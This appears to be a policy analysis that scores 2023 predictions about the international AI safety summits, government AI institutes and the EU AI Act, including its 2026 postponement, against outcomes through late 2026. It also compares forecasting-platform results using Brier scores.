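
These signatures fit Bennett's 2023 explanation that so many countries could agree only because the text required so little of them. They are harder to reconcile with the reason Britain had given in Paris, since the New Delhi text contains even less for a government that wants to discuss AI's threat to national security.

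### What the word counts can and cannot show

Counting "safety" is a crude measure because texts differ in length and can discuss danger in other words. The Seoul leaders used the word eight times in a declaration little more than half as long as Bletchley's, which is a higher rate. Ministers at Seoul used it 20 times, including once in "social safety nets". Two of the four uses in Paris refer to earlier summits.

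The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text, four times in the Seoul leaders' declaration, once in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text. The Paris use concerns "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation, rather than weapons or loss of control. Reading the texts in full also shows that governments were still writing about catastrophic harm in May 2024 but had stopped by February 2026.

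### The report, the institutes and the tests

The promises that needed scientists more than diplomats did better.

All the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, led the work. His team finished an interim version for Seoul and published the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Robert Trager of Oxford said in 2023 that the project could play a role like that of the UN's climate panel if it worked faster. It has worked faster, since the climate panel takes years over each assessment. Its influence is less clear. Ministers at Seoul promised to support future reports, but the Paris and New Delhi texts don't mention the report, although each summit opened within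 weeks of a new edition.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and a week later the government described it to Parliament as the first in the world. At Seoul, leaders agreed to link such institutes. The resulting network met in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the law firm RPC. By January 2025 it had ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US), and China has never been one of them.

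On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. Late in 2025 the network did the same and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The bodies kept evaluating models throughout, so these changes were much milder than what happened to the summit texts. For Mittelstadt they were hardly an improvement, since the British institute now defined its job more narrowly than before.

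Government testing rested on the chair's statement of 2 November 2023, in which the UK government recorded that tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after" companies deploy their models. Dennis and colleagues write that companies agreed at Seoul to give access for tests before release, and the American institute had begun such tests by October 2024, within a year of Bletchley and sooner than Rogoyski had feared. The weakness was that testing required the companies' consent, and none of the summits changed that. A government that wanted to test an unwilling company's model would have needed a law.

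### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 people in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the major AI laboratories. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that Macron said the participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

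The written result is a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), so a careless scorer could count it twice. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

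The signers promise mechanisms for shutting systems down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak.

The comparison with 2023 is unfavorable. Google, Meta and the US government had all taken part in the Bletchley session on testing, and the statement from that session did not qualify the timing of tests with "where appropriate". Ministers had also hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds by February 2025, but 21 months later the signers of a new text on the same subject still had no shared limits.

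The call shows that some governments still want to discuss the dangers that brought them to Bletchley. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that after the meeting the UK wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. But the call came from six countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley, and from a meeting separate from the summits. It should not count as evidence that the summit series kept its purpose, for the same reason that Trump's 2026 order does not count as the survival of Biden's.

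### Drift or growth?

Nobody has repealed, postponed or amended the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined it in October 2024. New Zealand's technology minister, Judith Collins, called it "an important international agreement" in Scoop's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. The UK government was still updating the page that lists the signatories on 13 February 2025, two days after it declined to sign the Paris summit statement and one day before it renamed its AI Safety Institute.

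It is also hard to show that the countries failed to implement the declaration, because they set only one date, a meeting in 2024, and kept it. The remaining possibility is drift, since the meetings held in the declaration's name have moved to other subjects, even though its text and list of signatories have not weakened.

Many people had asked for a broader agenda from the start, which is a serious objection to calling this decay. Hall and Ray wanted later summits to deal with misinformation, copyright and threats to elections, and imagined the series growing into something like the UN climate conferences. The declaration itself mentioned bridging the digital divide and bringing in more countries, and three times as many governments signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley. To people in Nairobi or Jakarta, a summit about access to AI may seem more relevant than one about the hypothetical misbehaviour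 of models owned by a few American companies.

The Seoul summit supports this objection. Ministers expanded the agenda to include innovation and inclusivity, but their section on safety was still the longest, and it was more specific than anything in the Bletchley text.

The objection that the agenda simply grew is weaker for Paris and fails for New Delhi, where the text has nothing on frontier risk. The critics of 2023 didn't get what they had asked for either. The Bletchley signatories had at least listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content as matters to address, but the New Delhi text mentions none of them. It covers skills, energy efficiency, science and access to computing, which are worthwhile subjects but mostly concern spreading AI rather than protecting anyone from it.

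A better defence is that governments divided the work. The institutes test models, Bengio's team writes the report, and the summits are free to deal with development and investment. The evidence fits this fairly well, which is a reason to score the declaration's scientific promises separately from its political one. The political promise still fails, because the countries had resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risk, including through future summits, and a summit text that omits the subject neither intensifies nor sustains that cooperation.

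### Scoring the claims

The marks follow the rules used for the executive order, with a third date added for direction. The 2026 marks are provisional because they describe the position in early December.

| Claim, read as a forecast | Direction (2024, 2025, 2026) | Mechanism | Timing | Extent | What people actually wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments will keep agreeing that frontier AI is a serious risk | 1, 0, 0 | – | – | – | Ó hÉigeartaigh described a consensus and hoped that Seoul would build on it |
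| Summits will keep concentrating on frontier risk | 1, 0, 0 | – | – | – | Mittelstadt objected to the focus |
| The summits will be regular | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Seoul 1, Paris 0 | – | Meyer said so, with dates |
| The declaration will come to little | 0, 1, 1 | – | – | 0 | McBride thought a large impact unlikely |
| The US and China will both keep signing | 0, 0, 1 | – | – | 0 | Hall and Ray asked; Tasioulas praised China's inclusion |
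| Large companies will use the summits to restrict open models | – | 0 | – | – | Liu reported a fear |
| Disputes over risk, inclusion and company power will shape later summits | – | 1 | – | – | Martin said they would |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mittelstadt get the same marks although they disagreed about nearly everything. One welcomed the attention to frontier risk and the other regretted it, but both remarks, read as forecasts, depend on that attention lasting. Neither predicted that it would, so the strict rule excludes both rows.

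The row on the US and China shows why fixed dates matter. China did not sign in 2024 and the United States did not sign in 2025, but both signed in 2026. A scorer who looked only at the latest summit would call the prediction a success. It scores 0 for extent because the text they signed in 2026 does not mention the risks they had agreed on at Bletchley.

McBride's forecast was too pessimistic about the first year but about right on the politics afterwards. He gets 0 for extent because the report, the institutes and the tests all outlasted the consensus. Liu's fear did not come true as he described it, since the Paris and New Delhi texts are both favourable to open AI. Large companies may still be content with a declaration that relies on voluntary measures, but the texts can't show whether the companies helped write it.

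Martin came closest to predicting why the summits' agenda would change. India, one of the countries he had named, co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, and the wish to include more of the world changed the agenda more than any argument about whether the risks were real. Like everyone else quoted here, he did not predict the change of government in Washington.

The table omits Bennett's forecast because it concerned regulation, which the declaration never promised, so the forecast could be right even if every commitment held. It seems to have been right. The closest thing to a counterexample is the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, which requires large developers to do something similar to what sixteen companies promised at Seoul when they agreed to publish safety frameworks. That similarity doesn't establish that the summit led to the law.

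The Next Web predicted in 2023 that domestic legislation would obstruct any significant international deal. The summits produced no such deal, but the prediction was wrong about the cause, at least in Paris, where the United States declined to sign a non-binding statement.

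## The EU AI Act: what was predicted and which parts slipped

The AI Act is a binding law with a timetable, so scoring predictions about it mostly means comparing dates. In July 2026 legislators delayed the duties on high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months. Nearly everything else took effect on its original date, and some of it has since become stricter.

Few people in late 2023 were thinking about whether the dates would hold. Their reactions to the Act mostly come down to five claims:

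- It would collapse in a dispute over foundation models.
- Technology would overtake it before it applied.
- It would drive AI companies out of Europe.
- It would become a standard for the world.
- Authorities would struggle to enforce it, because money, staff and technical standards would be short or late.

### A collapse over foundation models

In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for all foundation models to the draft Act. By late October negotiators were close to a compromise that would put the strictest duties only on the most powerful models, which mostly came from companies outside Europe.

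The compromise broke down on 9 November, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of a technical committee, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Two European developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, feared that the rules would hold them back as they tried to catch up with American rivals. The three governments also argued on principle that the Act should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper that proposed a code of conduct instead of legal duties (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

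Kohn and van Neerven warned that the dispute could delay the law considerably "or even cause it to fail", but they also called the outcome hard to predict and noted that legislators were optimistic. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". That is a judgement about the significance of failure, without an estimate of its likelihood.

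The clearest forecast came from the Fortune journalist David Meyer (2023), who wrote on 27 November in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the chances of the talks slipping into 2024 were "pretty high". Negotiators reached a deal eleven days later, late on 8 December. If "pretty high" means 70%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. His reasoning was sensible, since three large countries had just rejected a central chapter of the Act, but the European elections in June 2024 gave everyone a reason to settle quickly.

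The deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began on time in August 2025, and legislators kept them when amending the Act in 2026. Three governments had tried to remove these duties and had been willing to accept the high-risk rules, yet the duties have lasted better. One likely reason is that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so the duties did not depend on each member state appointing an authority.

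### Outdated, harmful or widely copied

Days after the deal, the Atlantic Council published a second expert panel, and its editors asked whether the law would keep up with new AI tools or "get stale". *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) quotes several critics, including Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from large technology companies. Castro thought legislators should have paused until they understood what they were regulating.

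Commentators who predicted that the law would go stale had a precedent, because ChatGPT had already made the Commission's first draft out of date. Technology moved ahead of the final law too. When legislators added new bans in 2026, they cited the spread of AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. But their ability to add those bans counts against the prediction that the law would simply go stale. It is too early to judge the prediction for the high-risk rules, most of which will not apply until December 2027.

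CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents large technology companies, warned in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) that the Act "could lead to an exodus of European AI companies and talent". Three days after the talks ended, President Emmanuel Macron called the plans "not a good idea" and said they could endanger Europe's competitiveness (Brussels Signal, *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says*, 2023). The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2023) was milder, worrying that legal uncertainty "may hamper" investment.

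Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, had predicted the opposite earlier in 2023. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, when technology executives threatened to leave the EU, he replied, "No companies will do that", arguing that it was the biggest digital market. His forecast is bolder than any of the warnings, since a single departure would refute it.

Testing either side would require counting the companies that left and estimating how many would have left anyway. Mistral was still a French company when it signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but one company is weak evidence. These warnings are more useful as evidence of motive, because politicians and business groups that thought in 2023 that the Act was bad for competitiveness had a reason to ask for changes later. Adam Thierer similarly anticipated the Republican case for revoking Biden's order when he complained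 about it.

Supporters hoped that other countries would copy the Act. Cyprus Mail (2023) reported the official view that Europe was a "global standard setter". Luca Bertuzzi, then technology editor of the news site Euractiv, was more careful in an article for the think tank CEPA. He called the Act a "make it or break it" test of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad. He thought its success might depend on whether other democracies passed similar laws, as several had after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

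One detail from the United States counts against the hope. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California and New York instead chose 10^26, the figure in Biden's revoked executive order. Judging the claim properly would require comparing laws in many countries, so this report does not score it.

### Enforcement, staff and standards

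Nicole Lawler, a junior staff member at the Atlantic Council, made the most concrete forecast about enforcement. The Commission needed new staff for its AI Office, but member states were trying to limit the EU's budget. She wrote that limited funds "will likely mean fewer staffers and resources" for carrying out the Act. She also pointed to the GDPR, which millions of small companies were reportedly still violating years after it took effect.

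Bertuzzi also noted that the AI Office had no defined budget. By his account, regulators imposed no serious GDPR fines until 2023, five years after the law began to apply. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had urged negotiators to strengthen the regulators, warning that enforcement would otherwise be a struggle. His forecast is conditional, so a scorer would have to decide whether the final powers and budgets met his condition.

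Standards received less attention in these reactions, although they turned out to matter most. The best warning came in April 2023, before the period covered here, when the Brussels think tank CEPS pointed out in *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would have only two years to agree on a series of standards. CEPS called that deadline "ambitious (and possibly unrealistic)". The first standard appeared in October 2026, about 41 months after the Commission had asked for the series.

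### Did anyone predict that the dates would move?

None of the people quoted here predicted that legislators would adopt the Act and then postpone its duties. Kohn and van Neerven wrote about a delay in passing the law, and CEPS wrote about late standards. A wider search might find one, most likely in business groups' 2023 papers asking for longer transition periods. But asking for more time before a law passes is different from predicting that legislators will grant it afterwards.

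Commentators who gave dates treated them as settled. Bertuzzi wrote that the Act would take effect in the first half of 2026. RANE (2023), a risk intelligence company, expected the Parliament to pass it in spring 2024 and the rules to take effect in 2025. Edelman Global Advisory, a consultancy, saw "uncertainty about the exact timelines for compliance", but only because nobody knew when the EU would formally adopt the text.

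On 3 January 2024, three days outside the window, Haber (2024), who ran the AI company Lakera, wrote that the Act would be enforced within 12 to 24 months "whether we like it or not". He was right about the bans, which began 13 months later, but wrong about the high-risk duties, the first of which were 31 months away even on the original timetable.

A forecast of postponement needed two steps:

P(duties postponed) = P(standards late) × P(legislators move the dates if standards are late)

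CEPS had good grounds for giving a high probability that the standards would be late. It was much harder to estimate whether the EU would then delay the duties, because it had other options. It could have published temporary guidance, asked authorities to enforce the duties leniently at first, or let them apply without standards. Someone who put the chance of late standards at 80%, and the chance of a delay if they were late at 40%, would have forecast a 32% chance of both. Even if that forecaster had been certain that the standards would be late, the forecast could not have exceeded 40% without more information about the politics.

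### How the delay came about

Without an official standard, a company has to show separately that it meets each high-risk requirement, which is harder and less certain. But the law did not make the duties conditional on the standards being finished, so the duties could take effect first.

Most of the reasons the standards were slow were visible in advance. Standards need agreement among many participants, and the Commission had asked the standards bodies to include small companies and civil society groups as well as large firms. The Commission's Joint Research Centre acknowledges that writing a standard from scratch this way can take a long time. Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and participation, and writes that the delay was "not a surprise to many people involved in the work".

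In April 2025 the standards bodies told Euronews that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025). Later that month a Commission spokesperson said the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies (Euronews, 2025). The Commission was still trying to fill the gap without changing the law. In June the Parliament's research service wrote in *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) that the Act should take "at least three years" to come fully into effect; the current figure is four years.

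Meanwhile, political pressure was growing. GZERO Media reported that Macron used the Paris summit in February 2025 to call for simpler rules. In *The EU AI Act* (2025), the business network BSR noted calls to reduce the Act's requirements and pointed out that the EU had already shown it was willing to reopen recent laws. Anyone forecasting in 2025 could have used that as evidence for the second step.

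CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that the standards bodies adopted in October 2025. According to the law firm CMS, the bodies cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. Several committee members warned that these changes could undermine consensus.

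On 19 November 2025 the Commission changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws that would delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that experts and members of the Parliament regretted the retreat.

Even close observers had trouble predicting this. On 10 November, nine days before the proposal, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported under the headline "No 'stop-the-clock' for the AI Act" that the draft contained no shift in the AI rules. It would be harsh to blame the commentators of 2023 for missing something that specialist reporters with a draft in hand did not expect.

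| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal |
| June 2026 | Parliament votes; final adoption follows on 29 June |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

The adoption date comes from the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's timeline lists 29 May, which seems inconsistent with a parliamentary vote in June.

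The amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. It came into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. In March, Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) had warned that those duties would start on 2 August unless legislators agreed otherwise. If legislators had missed that date, companies would have faced the full duties before CEN and CENELEC had published any standards to help them comply.

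### The new dates

| Duty | Original date | New date | Months after the Act's entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 24, now 40 |
| High-risk systems in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 36, now 48 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 24, now 36 |
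| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems sold before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 24, now 28 |

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which companies can test new AI under an authority's supervision.

The wait for the Annex III duties grew by two thirds and the wait for the Annex I duties by one third. If the new date holds, companies will have to start meeting the Annex III duties a week less than four years after the political deal of December 2023.

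The extra time may still be too short. Under the original plan, the standards were due in April 2025 and the first high-risk duties in August 2026, which left companies about 15 months to apply the standards. To leave the same 15 months before December 2027, the standards needed to be ready by about September 2026. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging that were still out for public comment, and two on bias and data quality that had not reached that stage. Danish Standards expected the first finished standard, on quality management, during the summer. It came out in October, when the rest were still in development.

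#### A postponement that exempts some systems for good

An AI system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. In the amendment, legislators clarified that this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if the first unit was sold before the duties began.

Suppose a company starts selling software for ranking job applicants in March 2027. Under the original dates, the software would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. Under the new dates, the company can keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting them, as long as the design stays essentially the same. Soares warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) that the delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules.

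The duty may never apply to such a system, so the change is closer to narrowing the duty than postponing it. How many systems will benefit depends on how often companies redesign their products and what authorities count as a significant change. Software tends to change often, so many exemptions may be short.

#### Where the law became narrower

Legislators also reduced some duties outright. They moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not make a product high-risk. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, but they must take measures to support it.

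Legislators rejected some of the Commission's other cuts. The Commission had wanted to let companies skip registration if they judged that their system was not high-risk despite being used in a listed area. Legislators kept the duty to register such systems but simplified the form. They also restored a strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

### What kept its date, and what grew

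The original bans took effect on schedule in February 2025, as did the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. Most transparency rules, including those on chatbots and deepfakes, followed on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause.

The amendment also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended to produce such material, or one without adequate safeguards where such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The bans therefore apply to general image generators as well as "nudifier" apps. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Parliament introduced the bans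 during the negotiations and that the Commission had not proposed them.

The AI Office gained the most power. It now has sole responsibility for AI systems when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, except in areas such as policing and banking. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can investigate and inspect companies, accept binding commitments from them, and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a violation continues.

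None of the 2023 reactions quoted here anticipated this growth. Lawler and Bertuzzi worried that the office would be too weak because it would lack money and staff, and more powers do not settle that worry. Legislators wrote in the amending law that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the office, which suggests that they did not consider the matter solved.

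### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, the AI Office had been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, since 2 August. The original bans have applied since February 2025, but the penalties for breaking them began six months later and depend on national authorities, which some governments were late to set up.

The AI Act's enforcement record is too short to settle forecasts of weak enforcement. If the Act followed the GDPR's course as Bertuzzi described it, the first serious fines would come around 2031. Investigations and formal requests for information come before fines, so they would provide earlier evidence, as would the number of member states with a working authority.

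Enforcement of the high-risk rules has not begun because the duties they impose do not yet apply. Enforcement will also depend on independent bodies that certify some systems before sale. Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that there are still few bodies qualified to do this under several EU laws at once.

### Necessary repair or retreat?

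Legislators defended the delay in the Official Journal of the European Union, writing that the late standards and authorities would raise costs too much to justify the original date. That date would have hurt small companies most, because they often lack the lawyers and engineers needed to prove compliance without a standard. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that business groups unanimously welcomed the extension, although some wanted further cuts for industrial AI.

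Critics saw it as a retreat under pressure. Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, describes the lobbying in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the AI research project ALFIE. Large technology companies asked for more time and simpler rules, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry. Some civil society groups thought the EU was giving up hard-won rights.

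The missing standards were real and are enough to explain why the Annex III date moved. They don't explain every other change in the amendment. For example, a late standard is no reason to soften the duty to train staff. The legislators' explanation also weakens their case a little, because it lists "common specifications, and alternative guidance" among the things that were late. The Commission was responsible for those, so it had helped cause the shortage that justified the delay it asked for. Its spokesperson had suggested this kind of stopgap in April 2025.

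The duties on general-purpose models also show that a chapter of the Act can take effect without standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Companies use a code of practice instead, although following it does not give them the same legal presumption of compliance. A code would have been harder to use for high-risk systems because many more companies make them, in fields as different as policing and education.

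But the EU also added bans and gave the regulator new powers, which it would hardly have done in a full retreat. The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which late standards forced a decision about the dates and those who wanted a lighter law used that decision to get part of what they wanted.

Raposo has a different complaint. She thinks the delay only bought time and the Act's main faults lie in its design. A standard meant to serve both healthcare and law enforcement may be close to useless for one of them, and companies still can't always tell which assessments apply to their product. She says the EU has given everyone "more time to remain uncertain". She counts the Annex III extension as seventeen months, but the dates are sixteen months apart.

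Her argument is strongest on the standards, since the October publication left most of the work undone. It is weaker on overlapping assessments because, as she acknowledges, legislators changed the procedure, though the change will help only if enough qualified bodies exist. The Good Lobby, a civil society group, also welcomed the ban on intimate images and said that the real test is how Brussels uses the extra time. A scorer can apply that test by counting the standards available by mid-2027.

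### Scoring the claims

The table follows the same rules as before.

| Claim, read as a forecast | Direction (2024, 2025, 2026) | Mechanism | Timing | Extent | What people actually wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act will collapse over foundation models | – | 0 | 0 | – | Kohn and van Neerven said it could; Meyer expected a slip into 2024 |
| Technology will overtake it before it applies | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | – | – | The Atlantic Council's editors asked; Castro wanted a pause |
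| It will drive companies away | – | – | – | – | CCIA Europe said it could; Breton said none would leave |
| It will become a world standard | – | – | – | – | Bertuzzi called it a test |
| Authorities will lack the standards, staff and money to enforce it | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | – | – | Lawler thought a shortage of staff likely; CEPS doubted the deadline for standards |
| Its duties will apply on the original dates | 1, 0, 0 | – | Bans 1, high-risk 0 | 0 | RANE, Bertuzzi and Haber gave dates |

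The direction marks for 2025 are debatable. All the dates in the law still stood at the end of that year, but the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and some national authorities were late. A scorer who looks only at the legal dates would reverse those marks.

The prediction of collapse gets no mark for direction because it concerns whether there would be a law at all. The claim about technology gets a provisional 0 for mechanism because the dates moved due to late standards, not new technology.

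The claim about enforcement scores highest, but no single forecaster accounts for its score. CEPS was right about the standards, though it wrote "possibly" and published six months before the window opens. Lawler published inside the window and wrote "likely", but her forecast was about the AI Office's staff, and the growth in the office's powers is weak evidence of how many people it employs. Under the strict rule, her forecast counts but remains unresolved.

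RANE's forecast was the least dramatic, and it was right. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and the first rules applied in February 2025. But like most of the others, RANE was forecasting when the law would start, which is easier to predict than whether the whole timetable would hold. The EU kept the first two of the timetable's four dates, kept the third for everything except the high-risk duties and a few smaller items, and delayed the fourth by a year.

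## What forecasting platforms said, and how they scored

People on forecasting platforms have to give a numerical forecast, which the commentators of 2023 did not do. Each question has written resolution criteria, and the site combines people's answers into one probability. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect forecasts with no money at stake, as did the think tank RAND. On Manifold people bet play money, and on Kalshi they bet dollars.

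Together, these sites had questions on all three commitments. Most were about whether governments would adopt something, and only a few were about whether it would last.

### Questions on the order

The broadest question about the order's survival was Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024). Its 31 forecasters estimated the chance that the order would "be revoked or materially amended before November 2028". The question opened on 19 January 2024 and resolved yes a year later, when Trump revoked the order. The last probability was 88.5%, which gives a Brier score of (0.885 − 1)² = 0.013.

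A narrower question, Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2023), had opened on 11 December 2023, nine days after Trump promised in Iowa to cancel the order. It concerned only the companies' duty to report, and applied only if Trump won. It could resolve yes only if, on 31 December 2025, every company training a model above the order's threshold of 10^26 operations still had to give the federal government the information that the order had required. Manifold's *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, a copy of the question, also includes the exact rule.

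The answer was no, because the duty lapsed with the order and California's 2025 law provides for reports to the state. In November 2025, the 43 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a yes at 3%, and the 18 traders on Manifold put it at 12%.

Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024) opened on 9 November 2024, four days after the election. Traders exchanged $38,220 on whether Trump would repeal or modify the order before 1 May 2025, and yes bets won. The market opened too late to show what anyone predicted before the vote.

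### Questions on the Act, the summit and Congress

The Metaculus question *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023), by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, addressed the issue that nearly stopped the Act. It opened on 10 October 2023, a month before negotiations broke down over that issue. It drew 92 forecasters, and the final forecast was 99%. The question resolved yes on 12 July 2024, the day the EU published the law.

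Two other questions were about when the Act would be adopted. *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) was posted when the Act was still a draft. The last forecast of its 55 participants was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) opened on 22 December 2023 with a deadline of 25 May 2024, which the EU missed. Only 40 people took part, compared with an average of 156 for the site's older questions.

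Metaculus asked whether participants in the Bletchley summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety" (*Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit make*). The question drew 43 forecasters and resolved no. Someone could dispute that result, because governments and companies backed testing before release, and the American institute was doing such tests within a year. Whoever resolves the question has to decide what words like "meaningful" require.

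RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* counted a law only if it named AI explicitly, created binding requirements for AI systems or their development, and passed before 2026. RAND excluded executive orders, research funding and bills that merely define AI. It also explained why the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images without consent, would not count, although both chambers had passed it. If the question had covered any law that mentions AI, the answer could have been yes.

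| Platform | Event | Opened | Forecasters | Last figure | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Order revoked or materially amended before November 2028 | 19 January 2024 | 31 | 88.5% | Yes | 0.013 |
| Metaculus | Reporting duty in place at the end of 2025, if Trump wins | 11 December 2023 | 43 | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| Kalshi | Trump repeals or modifies the order before 1 May 2025 | 9 November 2024 | – | – | Yes | – |
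| Metaculus | AI Act regulates foundation models | 10 October 2023 | 92 | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Metaculus | Date the EU passes the Act | 21 December 2021 | 55 | 30 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Good Judgment Open | Act published before 25 May 2024 | 22 December 2023 | 40 | 16% | No | 0.026 |
| Metaculus | Concrete and meaningful commitments at the UK summit | Before the summit | 43 | – | No | – |
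| RAND | US law regulating AI before 2026 | By June 2025 | – | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

A dash means there is no figure to report or score. The figure for the reporting duty is from November 2025, and the outcome follows from the question's rule.

### The last figure flatters everyone

These very good scores mostly measure how well people knew the answer once it was nearly settled. For a closed question, a site normally displays the last probability before closing, as RAND states beside its own. By the time the question on foundation models closed, the EU had agreed, adopted and signed a law with a chapter on them, so a forecast of 99% required no foresight.

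Earlier forecasts can differ greatly from later ones. In October 2024, Metaculus gave a 54% chance that the US would pass a law before 2026 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. A year later, it gave 10%. RAND's result suggests that Congress passed no such law. If so, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and the second has a score of 0.01.

Good Judgment Open's crowd finished at 16%, but its members probably spent much of those five months expecting the EU to publish in time and changed their minds as the deadline approached. The evidence is the site's ranking of participants, which compares each person's Brier score with the crowd's over the life of the question. The best forecaster beat the crowd by 0.98, and nobody can score below 0, so the crowd's score must have averaged at least 0.98. The site adds the squared errors for "yes" and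 "no", which doubles the score, so 0.98 there equals 0.49 by this report's formula. A crowd that gave a steady 70% to the wrong answer would score 0.49.

RAND's crowd did better. Its forecast was already 1% on 6 June 2025, nearly seven months before the deadline, according to a participant's record in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

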